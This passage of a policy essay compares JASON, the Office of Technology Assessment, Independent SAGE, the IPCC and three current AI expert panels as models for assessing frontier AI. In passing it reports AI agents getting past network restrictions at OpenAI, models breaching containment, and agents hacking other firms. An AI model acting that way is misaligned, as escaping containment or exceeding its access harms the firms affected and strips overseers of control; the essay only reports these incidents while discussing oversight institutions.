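In January 2017 JASON finished a study of AI for the Pentagon's research and engineering office, which wanted advice on where to invest. The members described rapid progress in neural networks, the layered systems that learn from data, but saw "no present signs of any corresponding revolution in AGI" (artificial general intelligence), as quoted in ITPro's *US scientists rule out AI as a threat to humanity*. They treated AGI as a small, separate field. JASON's *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence* recommended that the Pentagon's investment in AGI be "modest" and said that using AI to augment people was much more promising.

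JASON drew the line between AI and AGI in the wrong place, because general-purpose models grew out of the neural networks it had identified as the fast-moving part of the field. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind those models, five months after the study. By 2026 AI agents had got past network restrictions at OpenAI, and the Commerce Department had blocked two models from Anthropic. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risk* (2026) describes a forum in the US Capitol in September 2025 on what increasingly capable AI, including possible AGI, meant for national security. The Federation's partner was the Future of Life Institute, which works on large-scale risks from technology.

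Many other people were also wrong in 2017. Max Tegmark, a co-founder of that same institute, agreed that existential threats from AI were unlikely in the near term, according to Motherboard's *Elite Scientists Have Told the Pentagon That AI Won't Threaten Humanity*. JASON also got important things right. Its members warned that neural networks were "almost unknowably intricate" and failed in ways people had little intuition for, and they doubted that existing methods for verifying software would work on these networks. They also told the Pentagon to keep a group of knowledgeable staff tracking the fastest-moving areas, which was a good precaution in case their own forecast was wrong.

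Their methods may explain some of the error. All the briefings were unclassified and came largely from academics, so the members' clearances gave them no advantage. Reasoning from first principles also suits some questions better than others. Physics limits how small a rail gun can be, but in 2017 nobody had a comparable law for predicting what a much larger neural network could do.

### Two attempts to end the contract

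Late in 2001 DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, told JASON to admit two Silicon Valley executives and an engineer. JASON refused, saying they did not meet its standards. DARPA cancelled the contract and called the group too focused on physics and unable to adjust to the world after the cold war. Several members suspected that the agency wanted to control their agenda, according to Physics Today's *JASON Courts New Sponsor after DARPA Cancels Contract* (2002). DARPA's own contract was worth $1.5 million, but other agencies also paid JASON through it, so losing it threatened the whole group.

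Rush Holt, a member of Congress, wrote to colleagues that letting the Pentagon choose JASON's members "would compromise the objectivity and independence of the group's advice". JASON kept control of its membership, and in May 2002 an office above DARPA signed a new $3.3 million contract for the group, as Physics Today's *JASON Back in Business with New Defense Contract* (2002) reported.

The second crisis came in March 2019, days before the umbrella contract expired. The Pentagon's research and engineering office, by then JASON's main sponsor, cancelled the competition for a new one. It said it needed only one study and an open-ended contract no longer made economic sense. JASON was set up to do 10 to 15 studies a year and could not survive on one. The programme cost about $7 million a year. Aftergood, who follows government secrecy at the Federation of American Scientists, suspected that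 officials had tired of paying for "the opposite of cheerleading" (WAMC, *After Pentagon Ends Contract, Top-Secret Scientists Group Vows To Carry On*). That is plausible, but no one has produced evidence of the motive.

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, had JASON studies under way, so it stepped in and awarded MITRE an eight-month, $5 million contract, according to ExchangeMonitor's *NNSA Awards MITRE Corp. $5M Contract for JASON Studies* (2019). It later extended the contract. Congress then directed the Pentagon to use JASON "on an ongoing basis". The Pentagon responded by requesting no money for it, so the House added $3 million for overheads, as the Federation of American Scientists reported. Self-selection protected JASON from unwelcome members in both crises, but the group needed supporters elsewhere in government to stay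 open.

The Pentagon has sponsored JASON again since early 2021, when MITRE, the only bidder, won a contract with a ceiling of about $47 million. HigherGov lists the awarding agency as the research and engineering office, which had tried to drop JASON. By March 2026 MITRE had used nearly all of the $47 million, and the Pentagon decided to raise the ceiling. It also placed an order worth up to $7 million to run the programme until the end of February 2027. The Pentagon could order new studies under the contract only until 27 August 2026, and in May it began looking for a non-profit research centre to manage a successor. The contract's description lists plutonium ageing, space systems and cyber resilience as example study topics, but not AI.

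### Who the members are

DARPA's complaint about physics was reasonable, though its remedy was a bad one. JASON began to add other kinds of scientist in the early 1970s, after some acrimony, and biologists in the 1990s. In 2011, physicists still made up half the group, and only one member in ten was a woman. A group whose members choose their own colleagues and keep them for decades is likely to change slowly. To its credit, JASON took the biologists' arrival seriously and taught physicists to sequence DNA.

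The Nautilus Institute's *Essentially Annihilated* notes that JASON has no complete public list of members, and in 2019 only the chair and vice-chair acknowledged belonging. The public therefore cannot tell whether a member also consults for a company with a stake in a study. A similar group for AI could publish its members' names and interests while keeping its evidence secret.

### A JASON for AI

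Whether such a group could find enough top experts outside the companies depends on its task. Academics could probably do much of the work of finding flaws. The people who reviewed the hafnium bomb did not need experience building one. A statistician can tell whether a developer's tests support its claim that a model is safe, and a university security researcher can tell whether the test network resembled a real one. Predicting what the next generation of models will do is harder, because the people with the best evidence work for the developers. The 2017 study is a warning about relying on academics for such predictions.

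Recruitment would be difficult in either case. In 2011, JASON struggled to keep members coming back every summer because the work took time away from their research and families, and AI companies can offer far more than a daily fee. American clearances also normally require citizenship, which would exclude many researchers working in the United States. The group might have to admit people who had recently left an AI company, or who still worked for one. DARPA's candidates from Silicon Valley would seem less out of place on an AI panel than they did among JASON's physicists, provided that the panel's members chose them.

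Access is probably a bigger obstacle than recruitment. The NNSA can show JASON its plutonium data because its own laboratories produce them. No agency owns the frontier models, and a security clearance doesn't entitle anyone to see a company's test results. CAISI might be able to solve this by issuing JASON a task order, if its testing agreements with developers let it share what it learns.

The timetable would also need to change, since one long study each summer is too slow for AI. JASON already writes short letter reports alongside its full studies, and its managing contractor must host at least four meetings a year. The Pentagon would not need a new law to try this, because when Congress told the Pentagon to keep using JASON, it listed "existential and technologically-amplified threats to national security" among the subjects.

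## An office that answers to the legislature: the Office of Technology Assessment

SAGE and JASON both work for the executive branch. A legislature has to vote on what the executive proposes, and the experts who know most about a proposal are often the ones who wrote it. In 1963 Senator Edward Bartlett complained that congressional committees took their advice on government science programmes from the scientists who had conceived them and would spend the money. Charles Mosher, a Republican, told the House in 1972 that Congress was "constantly outmanned and outgunned by the expertise of the executive agencies". Both speeches appear in the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*, a history of the agency, which Congress created later in 1972.

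The idea of "technology assessment" came from worries about pollution and other side effects of new machines. But Kunkle (1995), in *New Challenge or the Past Revisited*, argues that Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) more because it wanted advice independent of the executive. Members had recently had to decide on a supersonic airliner and a missile defence system, and many did not trust the administration's figures. Opponents predicted an "Office of Technology Harassment" that would attack industry. Keiper (2005), in *Science and Congress*, recounts that the management writer Peter Drucker said the OTA was bound to be a fiasco.

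The founders' argument applies easily to AI. CAISI's staff report to the White House, so a member of Congress who wanted to know whether the Commerce Department was right to block Anthropic's Mythos model would have to ask the department or Anthropic.

### A board split down the middle

The founders also thought that both parties could trust an office they controlled equally. OTA's board had twelve voting members, three from each party in each chamber. The chair alternated between the two chambers. The board appointed the director for up to six years and could dismiss the director sooner.

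A study usually began with a request from a committee chair. The chair and the senior member of the minority party mostly asked together, according to *The Assessment Process*, published by the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). Staff checked that interest was broad and bipartisan, and the director took a proposal to the board. If the board agreed, a small team did the research with help from contractors and assembled a panel of 12 to 20 experts and interested parties, such as companies, unions and consumer groups. The panel met two or three times to suggest approaches and criticise drafts. OTA did not ask panel members to agree, and took sole responsibility for the result. As many as 100 outsiders reviewed the draft. The board then received the final version with a memo on the main criticisms and OTA's answers, and normally took about two weeks to approve the report. It went to the committee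 that had asked for it and then to the public.

Board members who voted to release a report confirmed that OTA had followed this process, but they could still dislike the contents. Blair (1994), in *Technology Assessment*, describes a member who voted to release a study of the textile industry and the next day issued a press release attacking some of its options. Some people thought this hypocritical. Blair, who was an assistant director of OTA, thought the member had acted properly both in voting to release the study and in criticizing it, and that seems right.

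The arrangement took a few years to work. At first, board members helped choose staff, and in 1977 the Republican Marjorie Holt resigned from the board, complaining that Senator Edward Kennedy dominated the office. The board then separated staff hiring and panel selection from the politicians' offices, which Blair considered crucial to OTA's reputation. In 1991 a joint project of two think tanks, one conservative and one more liberal, found OTA "considered highly credible by members of both parties", as quoted in Cato Unbound's *The Political Economy of Expertise* (2019).

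Unlike SAGE, JASON and CAISI, OTA also had legal powers to obtain information. Executive agencies had to give it information on request, and its board could subpoena witnesses and documents by majority vote, which required support from both parties because the seats were evenly split. OTA never used the subpoena power. Blair explained in Statecraft's interview *How to Assess the Future's Technologies* that the board included the chairs of powerful committees, who could pressure a reluctant agency themselves. Since a few companies hold most of the evidence about frontier AI, these powers may be the most useful part of the design to copy.

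### Options instead of recommendations

OTA's first assessment included recommendations, but the office soon decided this was a mistake. From then on, its reports set out options and the likely consequences of each. OTA made this change partly because choosing between options depends on values and other things that a technical study doesn't cover, and partly because Congress tended to ask about matters on which people were already divided. Blair thought that if the panel could have agreed on a course of action, Congress probably would not have needed the study.

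In Pielke's terms this made OTA an honest broker. It was also prudent, because a member could reject an option without rejecting the office, as the board member did with the textile study. But readers can often guess which option the writers prefer from how they describe the consequences. Blair accepted that some people would say this of OTA's reports but denied that this was the intention.

### The missile defence studies

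The hardest test of OTA's neutrality came after March 1983, when President Reagan called for a defence that would make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". His proposal became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), or "Star Wars". OTA expected Congress to ask about it, so it commissioned a former employee, Ashton Carter, to examine whether lasers and other beam weapons could destroy Soviet missiles soon after launch. Two senators on the Foreign Relations Committee, one from each party, asked for the paper before a hearing in April 1984.

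Carter, who had full access to the classified studies, explained in *Directed Energy Missile Defense in Space* (1984) that an unclassified paper could still give an adequate picture, because the important physics was well known and the plans were too vague for secret details to matter. He concluded that the prospect of a successful defence of this kind was "so remote that it should not serve as the basis of public expectation".

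The Pentagon asked OTA to withdraw the paper, citing "numerous errors". OTA's director, John Gibbons, sent the paper and the Pentagon's criticisms to three outside experts, including a retired air force general and a former under secretary of defense. All three praised the paper and told him not to withdraw it.

Warner (1984) makes the critics' case most fully in *Reassessing the Office of Technology Assessment*, written for the conservative Heritage Foundation. Warner considered all three reviewers unsympathetic to SDI. He also alleged a breach of security. An army official had warned Carter and his manager at OTA that the draft contained sensitive material belonging to other parts of the government, and they apparently published it without asking those offices to clear it. That was careless, if Warner's account is right. But the Pentagon was reportedly reluctant to request an FBI investigation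 because it would have had to identify the sensitive passages publicly.

Warner's complaints about procedure were better founded. Carter's paper was a "background paper", which did not need the board's approval. It cost $29,700, $300 less than the director could spend without asking the board. Board members received copies only the day before a senator released it. Journalists and politicians then treated one consultant's analysis as the official view of Congress's experts. Senator Orrin Hatch, a Republican on the board, asked the Senate Ethics Committee to investigate. His colleague Ted Stevens worried that Gibbons was "setting the stage for the destruction" of the office.

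OTA's two full assessments were more careful. The panel for the first, *Ballistic Missile Defense Technologies* (1985), included Carter, executives from three aerospace companies, and Frederick Seitz, a physicist who had co-signed a critique of Carter's paper. Warner still thought that SDI opponents on the panel outnumbered supporters by about four to one.

Congress ordered the second assessment by law. It wanted a secret version and a public one, and it specifically asked whether anyone could write the software. The panel again mixed contractors with critics, and the chief scientist of the SDI programme sat as an observer. The Office of Technology Assessment's *SDI* (1988) found that, on optimistic assumptions, a first system might destroy "anywhere from a few up to a modest fraction" of attacking Soviet warheads. It also found a significant probability that the system would fail catastrophically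 the first time it was used in a real war, because nobody could test the software realistically. OTA defined catastrophic failure as a loss of at least 90% of the system's performance.

OTA printed this finding alongside a reply from SDI officials, who said that the software problems were manageable and that the military had deployed other systems without testing them completely. OTA gave Congress five options, ranging from starting to build whatever was available to returning to the smaller research programme that preceded SDI, but did not choose between them. It also declined to discuss whether the research belonged in a programme aimed at early deployment, because Congress had not asked.

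OTA delivered the secret version in August 1987, but the public version did not appear until May 1988. The Pentagon refused to clear the last three chapters, on how an enemy might defeat or attack the system. OTA summarised their conclusions and printed their tables of contents so that readers could see what was missing. People who read the public version of Anthropic's risk report in 2026 had less help in seeing what had been left out. OTA also complained in the preface that withholding the chapters "stifles rational public debate". A JASON panel could hardly have made the same complaint, because its sponsor owns its reports.

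Reagan's officials and congressional Republicans disliked all three studies. The Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1988) reported that Soviet missiles might knock out the early system and that the software might fail, but did not mention the options. So declining to make recommendations gave OTA only limited protection. Most readers will draw their own conclusion if a study finds that a weapon the president favours may not work, and they would do the same if a study found a leading company's model unsafe.

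### Why Congress closed it

OTA produced about 750 publications. In its last full year it had a budget of roughly $22 million and about 200 staff. A full assessment took 18 to 24 months and cost around $500,000, excluding overheads. OTA's defenders argue that it paid for itself. *Fact Sheet* (Graves and Schuman, 2019) credits one study of the Social Security Administration's computing plans with savings of $368 million, though it is hard to know what Congress would have done without the study.

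The Republicans who took control of Congress in January 1995 had promised to shrink government, and OTA closed that September. Critics said it was slow and biased and that it duplicated other agencies' work.

The OTA was slow. A Congress lasts two years, so a study that one Congress requested could easily arrive during the next. Blair agreed that this was a problem, but he later worked at the National Academies, the main outside source of scientific advice to Congress, and thought they were possibly slower.

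The charge that OTA duplicated other agencies' work looks weak in hindsight. In the 1980s OTA completed 15 to 20 full assessments a year. Critics had expected agencies such as the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, to take over after OTA closed, but GAO produced 16 technology assessments between 2002 and 2019.

Newt Gingrich, the new Speaker of the House, accused OTA of bias, calling it a bureaucracy "made up largely of liberal Democrats". The missile defence studies are the best evidence for this view, and they probably lost OTA some supporters. But in 1995 Hatch and Stevens, who had been very worried about Carter's paper, helped introduce amendments to save OTA, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Annual Report to the Congress* (1996). The board's Republican chair, Amo Houghton, led the effort to save OTA, and some Democrats,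 including Harry Reid, opposed the agency.

Budget politics explains more of the decision to close OTA. The agency cost about 1% of what Congress spent on itself, so closing it saved very little, but the new majority could then say it had abolished an entire agency. The Heritage Foundation conceded that OTA did "good work and useful work" but still supported closing it because that would make other parts of government easier to cut.

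Blair says they picked OTA because it served committee chairs, and most ordinary members had little to do with it. The 1994 election replaced about a third of the members, and the newcomers neither knew OTA nor needed it. The political scientist Bruce Bimber, as quoted by Cato Unbound, similarly said that OTA's part in making policy was less "formalized or institutionalized" than that of its sister agencies. Members need the Congressional Budget Office's estimates of what bills will cost, for example, even when they dislike the results, but they could more easily do without OTA's reports.

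Kennedy wrote that OTA's supporters "won hands down on the merits" and lost narrowly on the politics. He was mostly right, but the two were connected, because OTA would have had more defenders if it had answered more members' questions in time for their votes.

### GAO's team and the attempts to bring OTA back

Congress never repealed the law that created OTA, so it would only have to fund the office and appoint a board to reopen it. In 2019 the House voted for $6 million to restart OTA, and a House committee on modernising Congress unanimously recommended reviving it, but the final budget left the money out. Capitol Hill Citizen (2025) reported that 34 House Democrats asked for the same amount in May 2025. The next month the House Appropriations Committee approved a 49% cut to GAO, according to the Center for Study of Responsive Law's *OTA*.

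GAO's Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics team comes closest to replacing OTA. It began in 2019 with 49 staff and had more than 100 by June 2026. Kevin Kosar, who studies Congress at the American Enterprise Institute, called it "better than nothing" in Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*. Blair thought it had not matched OTA's peer review or access to outside experts. It also answers to the head of GAO instead of a board drawn equally from both parties. The Ash Center's *Building a Modern Congressional Technology Assessment Office* (2024) proposed both expanding GAO's team and reviving OTA, with each specialising in different work.

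In July 2026 the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which Congress had created, published the latest plan as a draft bill. The *Tech FUTURES Act of 2026* (2026) would write the GAO team into law, promise its staff "complete research independence" and authorise $13.4 million a year. Any member of Congress could ask the team to appraise a technology assessment or recommendation from the president or a federal agency, which is very close to what Bartlett wanted in 1963. A companion bill, the commission's *Tech CONNECT Act of 2026* (2026), would give Congress its own science and technology adviser.

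Letting any member make requests would fix OTA's worst political weakness, because the team would have users outside the committees. But a request wouldn't need support from the other party. A member could ask for a study mainly to embarrass an opponent, and the director, with no balanced board to share the blame, would have to decide whether to do it.

### Advice in time for a vote

The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026), a draft of nearly 270 pages, sets out a framework for governing frontier models. It is one of several AI proposals that Congress now has to judge. Transformer found that briefings sponsored by AI companies fill much of the gap in members' knowledge. Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic together spent about $48.5 million on lobbying in 2025, though not all of it on AI. By comparison, OTA's last budget would be about $45 million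 in today's money.

If a committee had asked OTA for a full assessment when that draft came out in June 2026, the committee would have received it between December 2027 and June 2028. A new Congress would have been seated by then, and a study of what the models of June 2026 could do would be useless. But some questions last longer, such as how an outsider can check a developer's safety tests, or who should pay when an AI agent causes damage. OTA did its best work on questions like these when it started early. It studied whether the electricity system would fail under competition while the industry was still arguing about it, and found that Congress could deregulate safely if it was careful.

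OTA had difficulty starting studies early because the committee chairs on its board wanted help with their current business. When its second director, Russell Peterson, drew up a list of future priorities, the chairs saw it as a threat to their own requests. A revived OTA would probably need a part of its budget that the chairs could not claim.

A finished study can also help staff answer later questions quickly. After OTA published its assessment for the Clean Air Act debate, both sides of a committee could ask OTA's staff to model how a provision would affect a particular state. Staff who had spent a year studying AI testing methods could probably tell a committee within days whether a proposed test would measure what its sponsors claimed.

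Shorter studies are possible too. Germany's parliament still has a technology assessment office, which produced a study of generative AI about six months after ChatGPT came out. Blair wanted a mix of quick reports and full assessments. The quick reports would have to skip some of the panel meetings and most of the 100 reviewers, so they would depend more on who wrote them, and there would be fewer chances to catch an error or notice a missing option.

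Carter's paper shows the risk. Its reviewers found the analysis sound, but it came out without the board's approval or the Pentagon's reply, so it was easy to portray as one opponent's opinion. Board approval normally took only about two weeks, and an agency or AI company could send a reply in that time. Warner was right to propose that the board approve every publication and that OTA print the agency's comments, even if readers disagree with him about missile defence.

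If an evenly split board has to approve each paper, the members from one party could block any paper they disliked. A sensible rule would be to release short papers automatically after two weeks unless a majority of the board objected, so that blocking one would require votes from both parties.

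## Panels that assess AI in public

OTA published its reports only after its board voted to release them. In May 2020 David King, the UK's Chief Scientific Adviser from 2000 to 2007, set up a group that needed no such approval. The government had not yet said who was advising it through SAGE, and King thought the public should know. He recruited about a dozen scientists, called them Independent SAGE, and streamed their first meeting live on YouTube on 4 May. The government published a list of SAGE's participants the same day.

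The group later gave weekly public briefings. Its members used published data, showed their reasoning and did not have to please a minister. They also campaigned, urging the government in July 2020 to pursue "Zero Covid", which meant trying to eliminate the virus from the country instead of keeping infections at a level hospitals could cope with. That choice depends partly on how much disruption people should have to bear, and Vallance and Whitty left such judgements to ministers. Critics objected that Independent SAGE was mixing science with campaigning, under a name that made it easy to mistake for the official group.

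The objection seems about half right. The members said openly which policies they wanted, so they were not stealth advocates in Pielke's sense, and other scientists could check their evidence. But a policy demand sounds like a scientific finding when it comes from a group called SAGE. An AI panel could copy the open briefings and leave the campaigning to members speaking for themselves.

### Why work in the open

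When a panel publishes its evidence, outside experts can find its mistakes. In 2007 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate science for governments, published a claim that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035. Outside glaciologists pointed out that this was implausible, and the panel withdrew the claim in January 2010. The correction was slow, but most of those glaciologists would never have seen the claim if it had been in a classified report.

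Publishing also makes advice hard to suppress. JASON's sponsors can withhold its reports, but governments and the press received the first report from the UN's AI panel on the same day. A minister can still ignore an unwelcome finding, but can't keep it from the opposition.

Countries without their own AI developers may gain the most from public assessments. Most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess frontier models, according to the UN's *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). They still have to live with decisions that others make. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues note in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (2026) that the US order against Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models in June 2026 switched them off worldwide for 18 days. Few governments outside the United States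 are likely to have had their own evidence to judge that order. A shared public assessment would give them a starting point, and countries negotiating over AI would have fewer facts to settle first.

### The climate panel's summary

The IPCC is the usual template for an international panel. Hundreds of scientists volunteer to write long chapters, and experts and governments comment on the drafts. Delegates from member governments then meet the authors, usually for about a week, and go through the "summary for policymakers" line by line. The delegates work by consensus, so one determined government can hold up a sentence. The authors can reject wording that contradicts the chapters, which the delegates accept as a whole without editing.

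In return, governments commit themselves to the findings. Negotiators at climate talks can't easily dispute a sentence that their own government has approved. But the commitment has limits. In October 2018 governments approved the summary of a report on 1.5°C of global warming, and two months later the United States, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait refused to let a climate conference "welcome" the same report.

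The procedure also removes content and takes time. In 2014 the economist Robert Stavins, a lead author on international cooperation, complained that governments had cut about three-quarters of the text from one part of the summary because some of it made one government or another uncomfortable. The material stayed in the underlying chapter, which far fewer people read. Tony Oweke of the Council on Foreign Relations, who used to negotiate on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, writes that approval has become harder as climate change has become more politicised. The UN-backed panel on biodiversity, which has a similar procedure, takes three years to produce an assessment.

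Neither timetable would work for frontier AI. The United States or China would probably also want to delete sentences from a summary about computing power or cyberattacks. None of the three AI bodies described below lets governments approve its text.

### The International AI Safety Report

The oldest of the three panels began at the AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where governments agreed to support a scientific report on the most capable AI, with the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio as chair. An interim version appeared in May 2024 and the first full edition in January 2025. The second edition followed in February 2026, shortly before an AI summit in India.

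Bengio works with a team of writers, which Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl led for the second edition. A panel of experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, including the EU and the UN, comments on the drafts, as do senior academic advisers and reviewers from companies and civil society. The chair and the writers decide the final wording, so a government's nominee can object to a sentence but can't remove it. The drawback is that no government has agreed to the report's contents, so a minister who dislikes it can treat it as just the opinion of academics.

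The writers also found that a yearly report was too slow, so they published two shorter "key updates" in October and November 2025. The first covered new capabilities and what they meant for risk, and the second covered safeguards. These updates are probably the report's most useful innovation, because a government that had read only the January 2025 edition would have been nearly a year behind by then.

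The UK's AI Security Institute provided the secretariat for the second edition. This was practical because the institute employs people who understand the subject, but it means that one government houses the staff behind a report meant for dozens. There is no sign that British officials have shaped the findings. However, no treaty or statute requires the report, so it could end if the UK lost interest and nobody else took over.

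### The UN panel

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has a firmer legal basis. The General Assembly created it by consensus in August 2025, and more than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied to join, according to the UN's *FAQ*. UN Secretary-General Guterres said in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members* that three UN bodies reviewed the candidates: the International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. After their review, Guterres proposed 40 people, and the Assembly appointed them in February 2026 for three years.

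No country may have more than two members, and the United States and China have two each. On 3 March, the members elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner, as co-chairs. The panel then had to produce a report before a new intergovernmental forum, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, met in Geneva on 6 July. The panel met once in person, for three days, and more than 60 times online. Ressa said at the UN launch on 1 July that they had written the report in about a month and a half.

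The report is therefore preliminary, and the panel's first comprehensive report is due in 2027. The panel found that AI capabilities were improving faster than anyone's ability to measure or govern them, and that nobody could guarantee that AI agents would follow instructions. It counted more than 40 types of governance instrument, from laws to voluntary codes, and found that few had a good measure of whether they worked. It also listed subjects on which its members could not draw confident conclusions, including jobs and the risk of terrorists using AI to make biological weapons.

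The General Assembly limited the panel to non-military uses of AI. The panel may consider criminals who use a model to break into a hospital's network, but not an army that uses the same model against a power grid. This is a serious gap for governments that worry mainly about each other.

The panel also makes no recommendations. At the launch, a reporter asked why it had not said whether an international body should test models before release, given that the United States had allowed Anthropic's models back only the night before. Ressa admitted that the answer "may sound like a cop-out", but said this restraint made the report usable in both Washington and Beijing. Bengio said that when truth and preferences mix, "the truth gets distorted", and gave the political wrangling over the IPCC's summary as an example.

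Another reporter objected that the IPCC had spent decades describing the science and that this had not worked. Bengio replied that the Global Dialogue exists to discuss policy, and that he, Ressa and many colleagues take part in policy debates outside the panel. Keeping those debates outside the panel avoids the main problem with Independent SAGE. But OTA set out options without choosing between them, and the UN panel could do the same. For example, it could have compared several designs for an international testing body, with the likely costs and weaknesses of each.

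The governments of Germany, Japan and Spain funded the panel's work, along with the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropic fund with roots in the technology industry. The Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, headed by Amandeep Singh Gill, coordinates the secretariat.

### Has the UN panel shown that it is independent?

Tucker, Dignum and three co-authors, who work on AI policy at Umeå University in Sweden, published their critique a week after the report. They argued that the panel had not shown that it was independent of industry or states. Governments appoint the members, and the panel's deadlines follow the Global Dialogue's calendar. Tucker and colleagues could not tell whether governments would filter later reports, as they do the IPCC's summary, or whether the panel chose its own agenda. The donor list gave no amounts or conditions, and the secretariat belonged to an office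 with its own policy aims. They added that none of this was evidence that anyone had captured the panel.

They were unlikely opponents of the project. Dignum had served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, and Tech Policy Press, the website that published the critique, has itself received grants from the Omidyar Network.

The UN had already answered some of the questions that Tucker and colleagues raise. Its FAQ page, published before the panel's report, says that the panel's findings are "not subject to UN review or approval" and that the secretariat does not direct the scientific work. Governments chose the panel's members but did not edit the report, which says that the members had full discretion over its content. The members serve as "experts on mission", a UN status that required them to promise not to take instructions from any government. Tucker and colleagues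 therefore go too far when they say that the panel's documents do not address independence from states at all.

Who controls the agenda is less clear. The members can choose subjects for short briefs and plan some on child safety and the environment. But the UN report says that the panel "stands ready to take on new tasks as set by Member States". It would help to know whether the panel may decline a task, and whether a new task could displace a subject that governments want it to avoid.

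The strongest criticism is of the secretariat. Oweke recounts that UN agencies compete for money and mandates, and that governments wanted the agencies to give the panel only administrative and logistical help. Governments were also unwilling to put the digital office in charge of the secretariat, and wanted to draw on a wider group of UN agencies. Staff from other agencies take part, but the digital office coordinates the work and raises the panel's money.

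The one real safeguard is that the three people who helped with editing and drafting came from the United Nations University and answered to the panel on matters of substance. But nine other UN officials served as rapporteurs, and several came from agencies with their own interests in AI policy. The resolution that created the panel did not say how it should settle its rules of procedure, so the panel's independence still depends largely on good practice.

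Tucker and colleagues proposed funding the panel from a common pool, so that no donor's money could be linked to a particular report, and separating the scientific work from the secretariat. They also wanted the panel to publish its method and records of its deliberations. Pooled funding would take time to negotiate, but the UN could publish the size and terms of each donation almost immediately. The panel does not seem to have replied publicly to the critique. It should, because readers who suspect influence currently cannot rule it out.

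### The EU panel

The EU's panel has the narrower job of helping to enforce the AI Act, which sets rules for developers of general-purpose AI models. The European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. The panel advises the office on which models pose systemic risks and how to test them, and it can help national authorities that ask.

The European Commission appointed 60 experts on 1 June 2026, for renewable two-year terms, and lists Bengio among them. Every EU country has at least one member, and no country has more than three. Most members work in universities, and none may be an employee of an AI provider. The members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an Irish researcher, as chair. The AI Office and the Commission's research centre provide the secretariat.

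The panel's main formal power is to issue a qualified alert. The European Commission's *Article 90*, part of the AI Act, allows this when the panel has reason to suspect either that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk" at the level of the whole EU or that it meets the Act's conditions for systemic risk. The law presumes that a model meets those conditions when its developer has used more than 10^25 computing operations to train it. Developers of models with systemic risk have extra duties, such as assessing risks and reporting serious incidents, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) explains.

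An alert works as follows under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025):

1. Members decide to prepare an alert. Nobody has to commission it.
2. A simple majority of the panel, which means at least 31 of the 60 members, votes to send it. The alert must set out the facts and the panel's reasons, and give a contact at the company.
3. The AI Office has two weeks to deal with it. The two weeks start only when the alert is complete, and the office can ask for more information first.
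4. The office either takes action or closes the alert. It can demand documents, evaluate the model or ask the developer to take measures, which may include withdrawing the model from the market. It must inform a board of national representatives before it acts.

The AI Office must read the alert and make a decision, but it need not do anything about the model. The regulation requires the office to give reasons when it turns down a panel request for company documents, but not when it closes an alert. The Commission pays members only for tasks that the office has requested, so those who prepare an alert on their own initiative apparently do so unpaid.

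In July 2025, the Commission planned to rely on these alerts to monitor AI models for a year, until its full powers began in August 2026, according to *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap* (Bertuzzi, 2025). But it did not appoint the panel until June 2026, so nobody could have sent an alert during the first ten months.

The AI Office used its own powers to send developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. On 9 October the panel held a special meeting on recent cases in which developers had lost control of their models, and its members then contributed questions for OpenAI and Anthropic. The AI Office asked both companies about every case in which a model had breached containment, any effects on the EU, and what they had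 changed since. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* describes the panel's first in-person meeting, on 23 November, where members heard about these enforcement actions and planned work on evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation, weapons and loss of control.

The Commission's account mentions no qualified alert. The panel may not have needed one, since the AI Office was already investigating and was willing to use the panel's questions. An alert would matter more if the office were reluctant to act, for example because a trade dispute with the United States made investigating an American company awkward. Even then, the case could run into legal trouble because, according to Constantin (2026), *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, lawyers dispute whether the AI Act covers the incidents in which AI agents hacked other firms.

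### Speed, access and effect

| | International AI Safety Report | UN panel | EU panel |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Speed | Yearly, with shorter updates | Yearly, with briefs on chosen subjects | No fixed cycle; two weeks for the AI Office to handle an alert |
| Non-public evidence | No right to it | No right to it | Can ask the AI Office to demand it |
| Formal effect | None | Governments discuss it at the Global Dialogue | An alert requires a decision from the AI Office |

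The EU panel held its special meeting about three months after the OpenAI and Hugging Face incidents, although its formal procedures look the fastest. The UN panel published a report four months after its first meeting, which is very quick for 40 people from 37 countries, but the report's figures stopped in May, so it could not have covered most of those incidents. For events like these, a panel needs a way to publish a few reliable pages within days. The UN's briefs and the International AI Safety Report's updates come closest, though neither body has yet shown it can publish that quickly.

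The EU panel has a clear advantage on evidence. The other two synthesise what others have published, and Ressa said at the launch that outsiders get what the developers choose to share. For example, the UN report's references on Mythos include two of Anthropic's own publications. Tucker and colleagues pointed out that the UN panel warns readers about developers' safety assessments but relies heavily on developers' evidence for its claims about capabilities. The criticism is fair, but without any right to better evidence, the panel could do little except label the developers' figures more clearly.

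The EU panel can overcome this, but with difficulty. A member in charge of a task needs the support of a third of the panel, or 20 members, to request a company's documents. The AI Office then decides whether the request is necessary, taking trade secrets into account. If the Commission obtains the documents, only the member in charge and two colleagues may see them. If those three find something alarming, they would have to persuade 28 others to vote for an alert without showing them the evidence. The AI Office therefore controls much of the evidence for an alert as well as the response to it.

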